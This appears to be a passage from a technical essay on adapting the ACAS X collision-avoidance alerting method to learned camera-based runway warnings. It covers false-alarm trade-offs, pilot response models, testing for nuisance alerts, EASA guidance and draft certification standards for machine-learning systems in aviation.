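There are no recordings of how crews respond to a new kind of warning. Simulator trials can give a first estimate, but crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong. ACAS X had years of recorded responses to TCAS II, but the choice of pilot model still affected the simulated risk more than the choice between ACAS X and TCAS II.

The response also depends on how often the warning is right. In the last row of the table above, 85% of the warnings are false. A crew that knows this will look for the obstruction before going around, and some crews will ignore the warning. EASA (2026) lists both too much and too little trust among the particular problems of AI in aviation. The published pilot models for ACAS X use the same response delays whatever the alert rate. This was acceptable because the new system would alert less often than the one pilots already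 knew. The designer of a new warning would have to estimate the alert rate and the crew's response together, since each affects the other.

If a warning concerns one harm, such as a collision on the runway, the designer can manage the tradeoff between missed detections and false alarms by drawing the operating curve and choosing a point on it. Everson and Fieldsend mention the Neyman–Pearson criterion as a common alternative when the relative harm of the two errors is unknown. With this criterion, the designer sets a maximum false alarm rate and accepts the resulting detection rate.

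When several aircraft are close, ACAS X finds the worst expected outcome of each advisory across all the intruders, then picks the advisory whose worst outcome is least bad. This is reasonable because every intruder threatens the same harm, a near mid-air collision (NMAC). But a single neural network may report vehicles, animals and debris, which threaten different degrees of harm. Before the same method can be used for a truck and a bird, someone has to rate how bad a collision with each would be on a common scale.

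The false alarms may also differ in how disruptive they are. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* measures false detections by the speed a car would needlessly lose, and missed detections by how hard it would have to brake. The designers of ACAS X similarly judged how disruptive an advisory was by the change in vertical speed it required. For the runway camera, a false warning at 1,000 ft is a nuisance, but one just before touchdown could be dangerous, so the penalty for a warning would have to depend on height.

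Once the error and response models exist, solving for the policy is the easiest step. The table for the runway warning could be smaller than that of ACAS X, because the crew has only one manoeuvre to make. But the table would be optimal only under those models, which are the weakest parts of the method for a learned detector.

### Testing necessity and counting nuisance alerts

The designers of ACAS X could compare runs with and without the system because a simulator can easily recompute a transponder's readings for any flight path. Camera images are harder to recompute because, once a simulated crew goes around, the camera views the runway from positions that no recording covers. The simulator has to generate new images, and the detector may behave differently on them than on real ones.

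Whether the first warning was necessary depends only on what happens without it, so an ordinary recorded landing can show that a warning would have been unnecessary. Necessary warnings are harder to identify from recordings, because in most recorded runway incursions a controller or crew presumably intervened, and the recording doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. A simulation would have to supply the dangerous cases, as the encounter models did for NMACs.

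Where a counterfactual test is not possible, people can judge the cases. For the British controllers' conflict alert that Everson and Fieldsend studied, staff sorted recorded encounters into categories that included necessary, desirable, unnecessary and undesirable alerts. In the "unnecessary" encounters, aircraft avoided a conflict by levelling off normally. Staff thought alerts in these encounters were a distraction in busy airspace but a useful safety net in quieter areas. On their advice, Everson and Fieldsend left this group out of the optimization. Human labels can thus reflect the value of a precaution, which the NMAC test ignores, but they don't settle the cases where people disagree.

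Measuring nuisance alerts takes long recordings of ordinary operations. A designer needs about 3,000 flight hours without a false warning to show with 95% confidence that a system gives fewer than one per 1,000 hours. The ACAS X team could start with a large archive of TCAS II alerts, but no such archive exists for a camera-based system that has never been in service. Its designers could run it silently on airliners for a year or two and record when it would have warned. This would also avoid the bias of collecting only encounters in which an older system alerted.

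### Where designers have tried it

Within aviation, the measured alert rates come mostly from ACAS Xu. Networks trained to reproduce its table alerted slightly less often than the table did. The policy that Cone and colleagues trained from scratch alerted somewhat more often than ACAS Xu and was less safe. In both cases a network chose the advisory, but neither test used a network to find the other aircraft in an image.

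Work on camera detection has so far used the ACAS X approach mainly to decide how good the detector must be. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* designs the detector around collision risk, giving more weight to errors that are likely to lead to a collision. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* looks for the camera field of view and detection probability that would keep the collision risk acceptable. Setting requirements this way may be the most practical use of the method for learned models, because a designer can simulate detectors before building one and learn which errors are worth the effort of removing.

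The British conflict alert is an example of a trade-off measured on service data, although its rules were written by hand and only its settings were tuned. The settings that Everson and Fieldsend found ranged from one that detected 38.5% of genuine conflicts and gave alerts in 0.1% of harmless encounters to one that detected 67.9% and gave alerts in 3.7%. A setting in the middle detected 64.9% and gave alerts in 0.5%. Moving from that setting to the top of the range would detect three more conflicts in every hundred but produce about seven times as many nuisance alerts. The designers could see where further detections began to bring many more nuisance alerts, so they did not need to decide exactly how much weight to give a nuisance alert.

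Outside aviation, *Evidence of Absence* added a decision layer to a learned system that listens for approaching vehicles hidden from view. The layer used a Neyman–Pearson limit on false alarms:

| System | Hidden vehicles detected | False alarms per hour without a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Original acoustic warning | 100% | 350 |
| Same classifier, requiring a sustained signal | 88% | 185 |
| With the decision layer | 88% | 107 |

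The 42% reduction in false alarms at the same detection rate is uncertain because the hazard-free recordings lasted only 0.103 hours, or about six minutes. The rates in the last two rows, 185 and 107 per hour, therefore correspond to about 19 and 11 false alarms. The 95% interval for the decision layer runs from 19 to 214 per hour, which includes the simpler method's 185. The average warning time was also shorter, at 1.69 seconds against 2.29 for the original system, and 107 false alarms an hour is still far too many for a cockpit.

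### What aviation guidance asks

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by how much they leave to people. The runway warning would be Level 1, assistance to a human user, because the crew decides whether to go around. A system that flew the go-around itself under the crew's supervision would be Level 2.

For all levels, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for, whether the test evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions, and how representative the data are. Applicants should also explain how they handle alerts, overrides and training, and how they will notice if performance declines in service. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. These questions cover most of the seven requirements above, but the paper sets no limit on unnecessary alerts, so designers still have to propose a rate and defend it.

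The formal rules are unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and a second proposal is meant to apply them to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) opened draft guidance for comment until August that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation.

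EASA already wants evidence that there are no safety gaps anywhere in the operational design domain, the full range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. This is especially hard to provide for systems that use cameras. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA suggests dividing that range into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each. With ten intervals per variable, five variables give 100,000 boxes, which a computer can check easily. Adding light, rain, runway surface, camera angle and dirt on the lens gives ten variables and ten billion boxes, most of which would contain no recorded image.

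Engineers are also writing an industry standard. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only models trained by supervised learning and frozen before use. The draft applies up to development assurance level C, the middle of five levels, where A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. It excludes human factors and leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue. The committee's target for the standard was then June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives 31 December 2026.

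These limits favour a split design, in which a camera network trained on labelled images could come under the new standard and the table that turns its output into a warning could go through the same kind of approval as ACAS Xa. A single network trained by reinforcement learning both to interpret images and to choose warnings would fall outside the standard's first issue. Even the split design could not use the standard if a safety assessment put the warning above level C, which is possible for an instruction that crews are expected to follow close to the ground. The standard also leaves out human factors, so it cannot be used to determine whether the warning disturbs crews too often.

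### How good a precedent is it?

Katz and colleagues see the approval of ACAS X as a significant step towards accepting more complex decision-making systems, and suggest that it can inspire the new processes that neural networks will need. Their suggestion makes sense for traceability. Under aviation software standards, engineers should trace each piece of code to a requirement. In learned systems, according to a report quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". The individual numbers in the ACAS X table cannot be traced to requirements in the ordinary way either, but regulators accepted them because of how the whole system behaved in simulations, independent studies and flight tests.

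A neural network with frozen weights usually gives the same output for the same input, as the ACAS Xu networks do, although *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* argues that neural networks break this assumption. The difficulty is that nobody can state in advance the right output for every possible image.

The process used to reach agreement on ACAS X could also carry over to alerts from learned models almost unchanged, because it doesn't depend on how the alerts are computed. Katz and colleagues describe how regulators, manufacturers, airlines and the unions of pilots and controllers followed the design through the standards committees, with regular reports on safety and alert rates. Other groups evaluated the system independently. Katz and colleagues mention ships, road vehicles and spacecraft as other fields that face similar problems.

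The precedent is limited because the evidence for ACAS X relied on conditions that a learned detector usually lacks. Other aircraft reply to ACAS X with their altitude, but a truck on a runway may send nothing. Engineers could write down the model behind the lookup table and argue about each assumption. They could also test whether ACAS X improved on TCAS II, whereas a new kind of warning can only be compared with having no warning.

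The ACAS X method is hardest to apply to the aircraft that most need learned detection. Katz and colleagues note that gliders and ultralights may carry no transponder, and that the radar and camera sensors that could detect them can be difficult to model. American general aviation has about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours, about 160 times the rate for jet airliners. A camera-based warning could prevent many more collisions in general aviation than a further improvement to ACAS Xa. But small aircraft broadcast no resolution advisories for researchers to collect, and a private pilot's response to an alert is probably less predictable than an airline crew's.

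Stroeve's work on altimeter errors suggests that tuning adds another danger, because a search over costs can exploit whatever a simulation leaves out, even when the sensor is as well understood as an altimeter. If the simulated camera made independent errors, the search would favour settings that warn after two quick detections, since these would produce few false alarms and little delay in the simulation. On a real approach into low sun, the errors would not be independent, so the same mistake could produce both detections and trigger an unnecessary go-around.
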